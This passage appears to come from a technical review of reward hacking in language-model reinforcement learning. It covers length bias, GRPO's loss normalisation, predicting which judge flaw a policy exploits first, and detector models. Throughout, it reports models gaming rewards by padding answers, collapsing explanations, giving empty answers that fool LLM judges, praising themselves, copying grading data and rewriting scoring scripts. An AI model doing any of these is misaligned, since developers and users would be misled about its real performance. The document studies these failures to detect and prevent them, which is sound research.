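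Cutting the answers by 42% left their appropriateness about the same, which suggests that verbosity was not the main problem. Changing the scoring helped more. The researchers kept the wording of every item but sorted the items into groups that earned credit only if the answer satisfied every item in the group, and this recovered about a third of the loss. Under simple addition, a policy that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with easy items. Edits to the original model's answers show the same incentive. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

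So length may be mostly a side effect of collecting easy points. But an answer that grows to four times its original length and then loses 42% of its text is still about 2.3 times as long as the original. The test is evidence against quality falling in proportion to length, but it can't rule out harm that begins once an answer is twice as long as it should be.

Other rubric experiments also suggest that the content of the reward determines how response length changes. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training on the original questions increased responses from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters and produced 114% more hedging language, which the researchers interpret as padding. When they designed the questions and rubrics together, responses grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters. These responses were far shorter, but the rounded figures suggest that they grew by at least as large a proportion. *SERPO*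 (2026) trains a policy with rubrics that change as it learns. The full method made responses about 1.36 times as long as the original model's, while a version with fixed rubrics made them 2.29 times as long and scored lower.

Training can also shorten responses. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that in early runs rewarded only for factual support, responses shortened sharply within a few steps because saying less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. The researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. With a rubric reward alone, coverage rose but factual grounding collapsed.

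### A frozen reward learned from demonstrations

In most of these experiments the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares a fixed reward with one that is updated during training. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The method trains a discriminator, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a response came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the policy. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.

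The discriminator uses only eight features of a response: its length, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of five topics. It can also combine them in pairs. Since the features have names, a researcher can check the weights for shortcuts. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstration answers, separately for adults and for children.

As a diagnostic, Wiliński and colleagues fitted a simpler discriminator using only length and topics. On new responses, its score correlated with length at 0.94 for the adult version and 0.92 for the child version, higher than any of the reward-model correlations Singhal and colleagues measured. Wiliński and colleagues did not train a policy against this discriminator. The training results below come from the eight-feature version, which also had positive weights on length.

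The main comparison began with a three-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. With the discriminator frozen, mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. By the end, the discriminator rated the policy's response as more demonstration-like than an actual demonstration in about 92% of random pairs. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator on the policy's recent responses, mean length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens.

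A separate LLM judge compared each policy with the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training with the frozen discriminator reduced this to 58.1%, while further training with the refitted one increased it to 85.8%.

The same frozen procedure did not produce runaway length when training began from the model without fine-tuning, possibly because this model's responses differed clearly from the demonstrations and gave the discriminator real differences to learn. The fine-tuned model's discriminator could barely tell that model's responses from the demonstrations at the start, and may have relied on small differences in length that stopped being meaningful once the policy changed during training. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because each starting policy had its own discriminator.

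Wiliński and colleagues point out that a good reward can still correlate with length, because a policy may need to change its response length to match the demonstrations. If the policy writes 300 tokens where the demonstrations have 500, a reward that favours longer responses brings its length closer to theirs. That preference becomes a flaw if the reward still favours longer responses after the policy passes 500 tokens.

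### From a correlation to a training outcome

Training runs can test whether a correlation between length and reward, measured in advance, predicts what the policy does. For Singhal and colleagues' reward models, it correctly predicts the direction of the change in length. Responses grew more when the correlation was stronger, by 130% on WebGPT, 59% on RLCD and 27% on Stack. The harmlessness reward model, which had a negative correlation, produced no increase. The token limit on Stack left little room for growth, which weakens the evidence from this ordering. Four reward models trained on different data are also too few to establish how strongly the correlation predicts the size of the change.

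Training can also lead a model to produce responses unlike any in an audit. An audit of the fine-tuned model's 574-token responses would have shown little about how the frozen discriminator scored responses of 1,480 tokens. Length, content and formatting all change together during training, so a decline in quality as responses grow doesn't show that length caused it. Comparing runs that differ in only one respect, such as the judge or whether the discriminator is refitted, gives better evidence about what caused the growth. This comparison still doesn't show whether the extra words lowered quality, and an evaluator biased for or against length can give the wrong answer to that question.

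## Length in training with automatically checked answers

Automatic checkers don't reward length, but models trained with them often write much longer responses as they improve. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, rose from 2% to 37%, and its responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens. A language model works through a problem in the text it writes, so a longer response can include a check that catches a mistake or a second attempt by another method. If longer attempts at a problem earn more reward because they are right more often, a positive within-prompt correlation between length and reward is a sign that the objective is working.

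Across different problems, however, longer responses are usually less likely to be correct, because models write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 3,619 tokens when it was right and 10,720 when it was wrong. These averages pool easy and hard problems, so they don't show that writing less would have helped on any particular problem.

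The checker can also create a correlation between length and reward. It marks a response wrong if it can't find or read the answer, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that such responses tend to be longer. The correlation between length and unreadability was 0.475 for one small model and close to zero for models that rarely produced unreadable answers. A response that hits the token limit before reaching its answer also counts as wrong. Some developers leave these truncated responses out of the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, reports that this helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

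Chen and colleagues conclude that length is "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on solutions from a strong reasoning model increased its average response from 630 to 5,078 tokens and its accuracy from 47% to 83%. Training the original model instead on reasoning they synthesised with simpler methods increased length to 1,151 tokens but cut accuracy to 20%. When they continued training with reinforcement learning, the model trained on the strong model's solutions kept improving while its length fluctuated or fell.

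### How the update rule can lengthen wrong answers

Responses can also change length because of the way the training algorithm averages over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such effect to GRPO's objective. Without the clipping that limits each update, the objective for a group of G responses is

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of its token t under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. Each token therefore has a weight of Aᵢ/|yᵢ|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens has a weight of −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. The longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training discourages it less. Among right answers, training favours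 the short ones.

The gradient of the expected reward does not contain this division by response length. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token should have the full weight Aᵢ regardless of length. Dividing by length is like training on a different reward, the advantage per token.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give four answers to a problem: a right one and a wrong one of 100 tokens each, and a right one and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens each. Reward and length are uncorrelated, and the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Putting the advantage per token into the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.01, lowers the mean length of right answers from 550 tokens to 360 and raises that of wrong answers from 550 to 740. The overall mean falls from 550 to 455, though a very small update would leave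 it unchanged. Dividing the advantage by length can therefore make wrong answers much longer without increasing the overall mean, which also depends on how right and wrong answers differ in length to begin with.

Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Once the reward's rise slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO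 had similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show that removing the division by length caused the whole effect.

Many developers had been dividing by length without meaning to. PPO's formula does not include the division, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. They suspect it came from pre-training code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

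Other measurements show an effect in the same direction but suggest that it can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO increased the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which fits the explanation that outputs grow because the penalty on long wrong answers is weakened.

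### Later work on the correction

A practical guide from November 2026, *What Broke & Why*, still presents Dr. GRPO as the fix for this problem, but there is less agreement in other work from 2026. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that giving every token equal weight gives longer responses more total weight. If a group has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the wrong ones are twice as long, they contribute twice as much to the update. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same objection to averaging over all tokens in a batch. It is debatable whether this is a bias, because the gradient of the expected reward requires equal weight per token. The practical complaint is that a few very long responses can dominate an update and make training unstable.

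Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on two models and two sets of problems. Averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, while averaging within each response first, as GRPO does, gave higher final accuracy in three. Their own method averages tokens separately over right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

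Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the length bias in GRPO not very significant, because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a much stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In their runs, clipping removed more wrong responses than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominated. With every other setting the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Multiplying each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length, stopped the collapse in length and improved accuracy.

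Response length also depended on the training problems. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model with GSPO on image-based questions alone, its responses became shorter, but they lengthened when mathematics problems that required more working were added. GRPO's division by response length can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to list the objects in dense images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so the division pushed the model to list fewer objects.

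A length probe would miss all of this, because it tests the scorer and the cause is in the loss. To find the cause, a developer would have to read the code or compare runs that differ only in how they average the loss over tokens.

### Rewarding length on purpose

Since better reasoning often comes with longer responses, some researchers have tried rewarding length directly. Chen and colleagues used

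R = L / L_max + c

where L is the response length, L_max is the token limit, and c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer can never score above 0 and a right one always scores above 1, so the length bonus appears too small to matter. It matters most when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong. *EFRame* (2025) warns that GRPO then bases the advantages entirely on the secondary reward. If four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3 whatever the size of the bonus, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

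With this reward, responses grew quickly, fewer of them finished within the length limit, and accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues call this length hacking. Xin, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) and found that 52.9% of responses were being truncated by step 54.

True performance fell here, but the policy didn't simply gain reward by giving up accuracy, because running out of tokens on a problem it could solve reduced its score from above 1 to 0. The increase in length may have started on problems it couldn't solve, where a longer failure scored better than a short one, and then spread to the rest.

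A probe that measures the correlation between length and reward could miss even a length bonus written into the reward. Suppose the limit is 20,000 tokens, and a policy's right answers to a problem have about 3,600 tokens and its wrong ones about 10,700. The right answers score about 1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.5, so the correlation across all answers is negative. It would be exactly 1 if computed separately for right and wrong answers. A developer can easily make this split when the task is checkable.

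Xin and colleagues obtained a much better result with a different length reward and no reference answers. The policy earned one point for an answer in the expected mathematical format. The length reward rose from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the token limit, then fell to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response could not earn a positive total. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards.

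| Starting model | Before training | Correct answer | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

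The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did better without reference answers than with them, but more than half of its 3.8-point lead comes from two extra problems on the 30-question AIME. With a second length reward, which had the same peak but rose and fell linearly, the model scored 51.0, slightly below its score with the format reward alone. These results weaken the evidence that rewarding length improved this model, although adding the original length reward raised the average for all six models.

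Most of the improvement for the Qwen models came from format. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 63% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, and after training with format and length it solved 67%. Xin and colleagues infer that training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. A weaker starting model would have less knowledge to use.

When Xin and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the seven-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter as its accuracy rose. When they rewarded format and length instead, responses shortened for about 30 steps and then grew, and accuracy increased during the growth. Some responses repeated phrases to fill space, but true performance did not fall overall. The peak in the length reward was important, because under a version that never declined with length, responses soon reached the token limit, as they had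 in Chen and colleagues' work.

### When responses shrink

If the reward depends only on a label, the easiest way to earn it may be to give the label alone. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke its policies and to explain their decisions. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models often wrote almost nothing before giving a verdict of true or false.

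The researchers describe this as reward hacking, but whether it was depends on what they wanted from the model. They report that label accuracy soon stopped rising, not that it fell, so a developer who needed only labels would have lost little and saved computing time, while a moderator who needed to review the reasoning would have lost most of it. Measured factual errors fell during training, but mainly because the shorter explanations made fewer claims.

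Adding a reward for explanations within a target length range raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.54 on one model but left it at 0.49 on another. Also rewarding reasoning quality, graded against a rubric, raised the two scores to 0.60 and 0.61. The confidence intervals overlap, but these results give little reason to think that the explanations lacked only length. The team had also adopted GSPO's normalisation over whole sequences, so the update rule may have contributed to the collapse.

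*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports an even sharper collapse in response length, in an eight-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 points for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, with up to one more point for including the markers around the reasoning and the answer. Late in training, responses suddenly grew longer and the reward dropped. Length then fell to nine tokens, just enough for the markers and the prediction, and the reward recovered to its earlier level.

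The nine-token model's predictions did not get measurably worse on this test. It was right on 72.7% of test pairs, compared with 71.4% for a version that first learned from examples of reasoning and continued to explain its choices. A model fine-tuned to give only the label scored 77.1%. However, the nine-token model had stopped producing the explanations that the researchers wanted, and the format reward still gave it credit for empty reasoning.

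Mule and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by penalising responses under 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Training with Dr. GRPO, which removes the length bias from the loss but doesn't give the model a reason to explain its choices, also reduced the reasoning over time, even after the model had been shown examples of reasoning. The model sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea "more recent" when it had no information about dates.

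### Exploits unrelated to response length

A model that can edit files may be able to change the test instead of its answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models with command-line access on tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. It defines tampering as changing the code or settings that measure success, for example by rewriting a scoring script. Such an edit can take one line or many. In another exploit, a model copied answers from a file of grading data in two steps, while the honest solution took about eight. LLM judges can have a similar weakness, since some of them accept almost empty answers.

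Thaman also reports that exploits become more common as "chain length" increases, but chain length here means the number of dependent tasks, from two to seven, not the number of words or tokens. The exploit rate rises sharply at five tasks. Thaman thinks this is because the fifth task is the first one the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm its own work. A correlation between response length and reward would not measure this effect.

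The table below compares the main cases. None of these researchers ran a length probe, so the last column is inferred from the rewards they used. It assumes that the probe measures the correlation between length and reward within each prompt before training, and that only a positive correlation raises a warning.

| Case | What length did | Likely cause | What the probe would have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
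| Chen and colleagues, correct answers | Grew as accuracy rose | Longer reasoning solved more problems | A false alarm if longer attempts were right more often |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Wrong answers grew | Division by response length in the loss | No warning from the loss |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, GSPO | Shrank on image questions | Clipping and division by length | No warning |
| Chen and colleagues, length bonus | Grew until many responses hit the limit | A reward that rose with every token | A warning, unless wrong answers were much longer than right ones |
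| Xin and colleagues, format and length | Shrank, then grew as accuracy rose | Format first, then a length reward with a peak | A false alarm if most responses were below the peak |
| Liu, Lu and colleagues, moderation | Explanations fell from about 250 words to under 50 | A reward for labels alone, perhaps with help from the update rule | Probably no warning |
| Mule and colleagues, idea comparison | Grew, then collapsed to nine tokens | A reward that ignored the content of the reasoning | Probably no warning |
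| Thaman, tampering | No necessary change | Access to the code or settings that measured success | No reliable warning |

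## Predicting before training which flaw will be exploited

A scorer can have many flaws, and a policy trained against it may exploit only one of them. Knowing that a scorer favours long answers is not enough to predict padding, because the policy may find an easier flaw first. Lyu and colleagues tested whether measurements taken before training can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied short, empty answers that fool LLM judges rather than padding, but a length probe would have to pass the same kind of test.

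### Exposure

Because a policy can learn an exploit only if it produces it and the judge rewards it, Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

Here p is the policy's propensity, the share of its responses that show the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. N is the number of responses per training step, which was 256. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. A pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A second pattern that the policy produces only 0.5% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

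The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered mathematics problems. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker separately recorded whether the answers were right. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and opening phrases with no working after them. They measured false-positive rates by giving each judge a fixed example of each pattern on 471 problems. They measured propensity by drawing 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% of the number that one training run generates.

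The unmodified policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore "seeded" the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern is the same at every share, so the rotation separates the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

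Seeding makes the experiment less realistic because exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally have. The results therefore show which of several available exploits a policy adopts first, not whether it would have found any of them without seeding. Three control runs without seeding produced no exploitation in 300 steps.

### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

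Lyu and colleagues trained policies with GRPO in 36 main runs. Twenty-four core runs combined four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more used three held-out judges to test whether the predictions carried over, and the last three were the controls. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points for two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs.

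| Score measured before training | Runs in which the first exploited pattern had the highest score | AUROC on the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate has almost as high an AUROC as exposure, probably because ruling out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts is enough to achieve this. It is much worse at choosing among the patterns that a judge often accepts, which is what a developer with a flawed judge needs to do.

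The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's own answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, yet policies exploited that model in just one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems.

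The 12 successes are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be, because those runs share three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies, each from its own starting point and with only two seeded patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure but the other was higher on one of exposure's two factors: false-positive rate in four runs and propensity in two. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs.

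They also repeated four earlier runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where the blocked pattern had originally been exploited first, blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy exploited another flaw instead.

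Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was almost inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula gives about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the six runs with two seeded patterns, exploitation began 27% to 38% earlier than predicted, but still within the 90% windows that the researchers had recorded.

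These predictions cover only the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one exploit appears in most of a group's responses, another can spread only if it earns a higher average reward. A policy might begin by padding its answers and later switch to something the scorer rewards more reliably. A length probe on the starting policy would miss that switch.

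### Hard problems and the link to length

Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. GRPO's advantage formula accounts for the direction of this difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of about 1.9, and about 64% of responses to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

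An accepted exploit doesn't help the policy much if ordinary answers do just as well. In the blocked run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, with q₀ for that overall acceptance rate:

p · (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

This raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by lowering the scores of patterns on easy problems. It also ranked the first exploited pattern highest in the same 12 main runs.

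The score is the covariance between producing the pattern and earning the reward, as in the derivation for the optimal policy, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. For length, this equals the length–reward correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of length. Lyu and colleagues didn't test length, but their results are a reason to report both the correlation and how much the policy's lengths vary.

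A length probe avoids seeding, the least realistic part of the experiment, because a policy already produces longer and shorter answers to the same prompt. However, it would probably have given no useful warning in these runs, because the exploits made responses shorter.

### Rare features and rewards that add up

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, and this cutoff correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs on the held-out judges. It is not a general safety threshold, however, because patterns with lower exposure have taken off in other experiments. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a one-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for one arbitrary word. "Copper" initially appeared in 0.31% of the stories, or about 0.4 stories per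 batch of 128, and reached half of them after 45 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100.

The learning rate was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used, which may explain much of the difference. The starting rates are also rough, because the published ones are all multiples of 1/640 and the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. Even so, a rare pattern can become common within 100 steps if the policy produces it at all and the updates are large enough.

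Prime Intellect also found that easy tasks didn't prevent hacking. In another experiment, the model had to follow writing rules while a hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, and after 47 or 51 steps when the model already satisfied them perfectly. It took 58 or 77 steps when the model could still get better at following the rules.

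The two studies probably disagree about easy tasks because their rewards work differently. Lyu and colleagues' judges give one mark for an accepted answer, so an exploit earns no more than a right answer, and right answers are common on easy problems. Prime Intellect's bonus is added to the task reward, so when every response follows the rules perfectly, only the hidden word can raise the reward further. A scorer with length bias resembles Prime Intellect's setup, because padding can raise the score of an answer that is already correct. Easy prompts would therefore offer little protection against padding.

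### When a shortcut goes with success

Some features are hard to exploit early because they interfere with the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment for studying how quickly policies find different biases. One LLM judge grades a response against a rubric. A second checks for a chosen feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it is present. Because the researchers know the size of this bonus, they can track the rubric score without it.

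A four-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, a fixed output structure, a tone with phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of feature and question type.

The researchers date the onset using the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. Both must be past their thresholds at the same time. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common resulting step. They then compared these dates with an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If the feature appears in 10% of unsuccessful responses,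 a ratio of 0.53 means it appears in 5.6% of successful ones.

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Output structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

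Within each set of questions, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature that often appears in successful responses spreads along with them, before the policy has separately learned that the feature earns a bonus. The order stayed the same when they changed the size of the bonus.

Six runs is a small sample, and the highest ratios are barely above 1. The evidence that conflict with the task delays a shortcut is stronger than the evidence that usefulness speeds it up. The measurement also isn't strictly a prediction before training, since it uses the first 60 steps of training and one policy began hacking at step 68.

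An odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy produces the feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the features may have been too rare in the two combinations where no hacking occurred. The covariance takes in both influences. If a share p of responses has the feature, its covariance with the total reward is

covariance with the rubric score + 0.5 · p(1 − p)

The first term is negative when the behaviour conflicts with the task, and the second is small when the behaviour is rare. Shapira and colleagues derive the same factor, p(1 − p), for sycophancy, and conclude that training hardly changes a behaviour that the starting policy almost always or almost never shows.

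CHERRL didn't include a reward for length, so applying its results to length is an inference. Longer answers often satisfy more of a rubric, which would give length an odds ratio above 1 and suggests that a policy would start to exploit a length bonus early. Writing more is also easy, so length may spread quickly once hacking begins. The feature that spread slowly in CHERRL was the output structure, which the model produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features. But if length spreads early because it accompanies success, some of the early growth is real improvement, and an alarm at that point could be false.

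The first flaw a policy exploits isn't necessarily the most harmful. Self-praise was the last to be exploited on both sets of questions and did the most damage. On the health benchmark, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without any bonus. The policies rewarded for tone and for particular words began hacking hundreds of steps earlier and scored 43.2 and 44.4, respectively.

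### Length and flattery inside a reward model

A developer who finds a length exploit may want to check for sycophancy as well. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good responses. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representations as input because the final scores barely separate the two groups. Among responses that scored above 0.85, the good ones averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89.

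The researchers trained separate Auditors on sycophancy, length bias and cheating on code tests. The length Auditor had an AUROC of 0.79 on new length exploits. The length and sycophancy Auditors each reached 0.75 to 0.77 when tested on the other flaw, but transfer between either flaw and code cheating was only 0.55 to 0.62. The reward model therefore seems to represent padded and flattering answers in similar ways.

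The similarity was strong enough to be useful in training. When Beigi and colleagues used the Auditor trained on sycophancy to reduce the reward for suspicious responses, average length fell to 178 tokens, compared with 347 under ordinary PPO. Part of the contrast with code may arise because length and sycophancy both involve ordinary prose, and an Auditor trained on prose may work better on more prose than on programs.

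This method trains a policy to search for exploits, so it takes much more compute than scoring a fixed set of responses. It can uncover flaws that nobody thought to measure, but the policy the developer eventually trains may exploit different ones.

### A prediction from game length

One small experiment did use a length correlation to predict hacking. The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes training a half-billion-parameter model to play the word-guessing game Wordle. One run used a deliberately flawed reward that added up points for letter clues on every turn, so a slow game could earn more than a quick win. In 200 games by the starting policy, the correlation between the number of turns and the reward was 0.47. Two-turn games earned about 1.06 points on average and six-turn games about 2.00. The author therefore expected training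 to produce hacking.

Partway through the run, the average game length rose to six turns and the reward increased sharply. By the end, the average had fallen to 3.75 turns. The final policy solved 58% of games, compared with 60.5% before training, and its average clue score per turn was almost unchanged, so it did not meet the author's criterion for hacking. A second run, without a KL penalty, did not meet it either.

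The behaviour the correlation predicted appeared midway through training but did not last, so the correlation was a false alarm only if judged by the final policy. The experiment used a single random seed and measured length in turns rather than tokens. The correlation also seems to pool games with different secret words, whereas GRPO compared games with the same word, so a within-word correlation might have been weaker or stronger.

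### What would validate a length probe

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a length probe predicts exploitation across many scorers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that a large comparison is possible: it compared benchmark scores for 113 reward models with their results in best-of-N selection. The benchmark scores predicted those results well, but performance in training also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

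Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for such a test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it, and warns that accuracy may not reveal overoptimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that different reward models work best for different starting policies, so a validation study should test each reward model with more than one starting policy.

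Some of the scorers should be ordinary reward models and judges, and others should have a flaw of known size. To build the second kind, a researcher could use CHERRL's method, taking a judge with little length bias and adding a per-token bonus at several strengths. An identical run without the bonus would show how much of any decline in quality the bonus had caused. The set should also include scorers that favour length because longer answers really are better, to measure false alarms, and scorers with serious flaws unrelated to length, to show which kinds of exploit the probe misses.

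The starting policies should differ in how much their response lengths vary. Lyu and colleagues learned most from the runs in which exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. A length study could likewise choose cases where the correlation is high but the covariance is low, and the reverse.

Before training, the researchers would record each probe value, the cutoff for an alarm and the expected change in length. They would set the cutoff on one group of scorers and test it on judges and reward models from other families. During training, they would need to evaluate responses at several checkpoints, using an evaluator with no length bias, to catch temporary exploits like the one in the Wordle run. A scorer would count as exploited through length only if responses grew and quality fell below that of the matching run without the bonus. Ordinary reward models have no such matching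 run, so their labels would be less certain.

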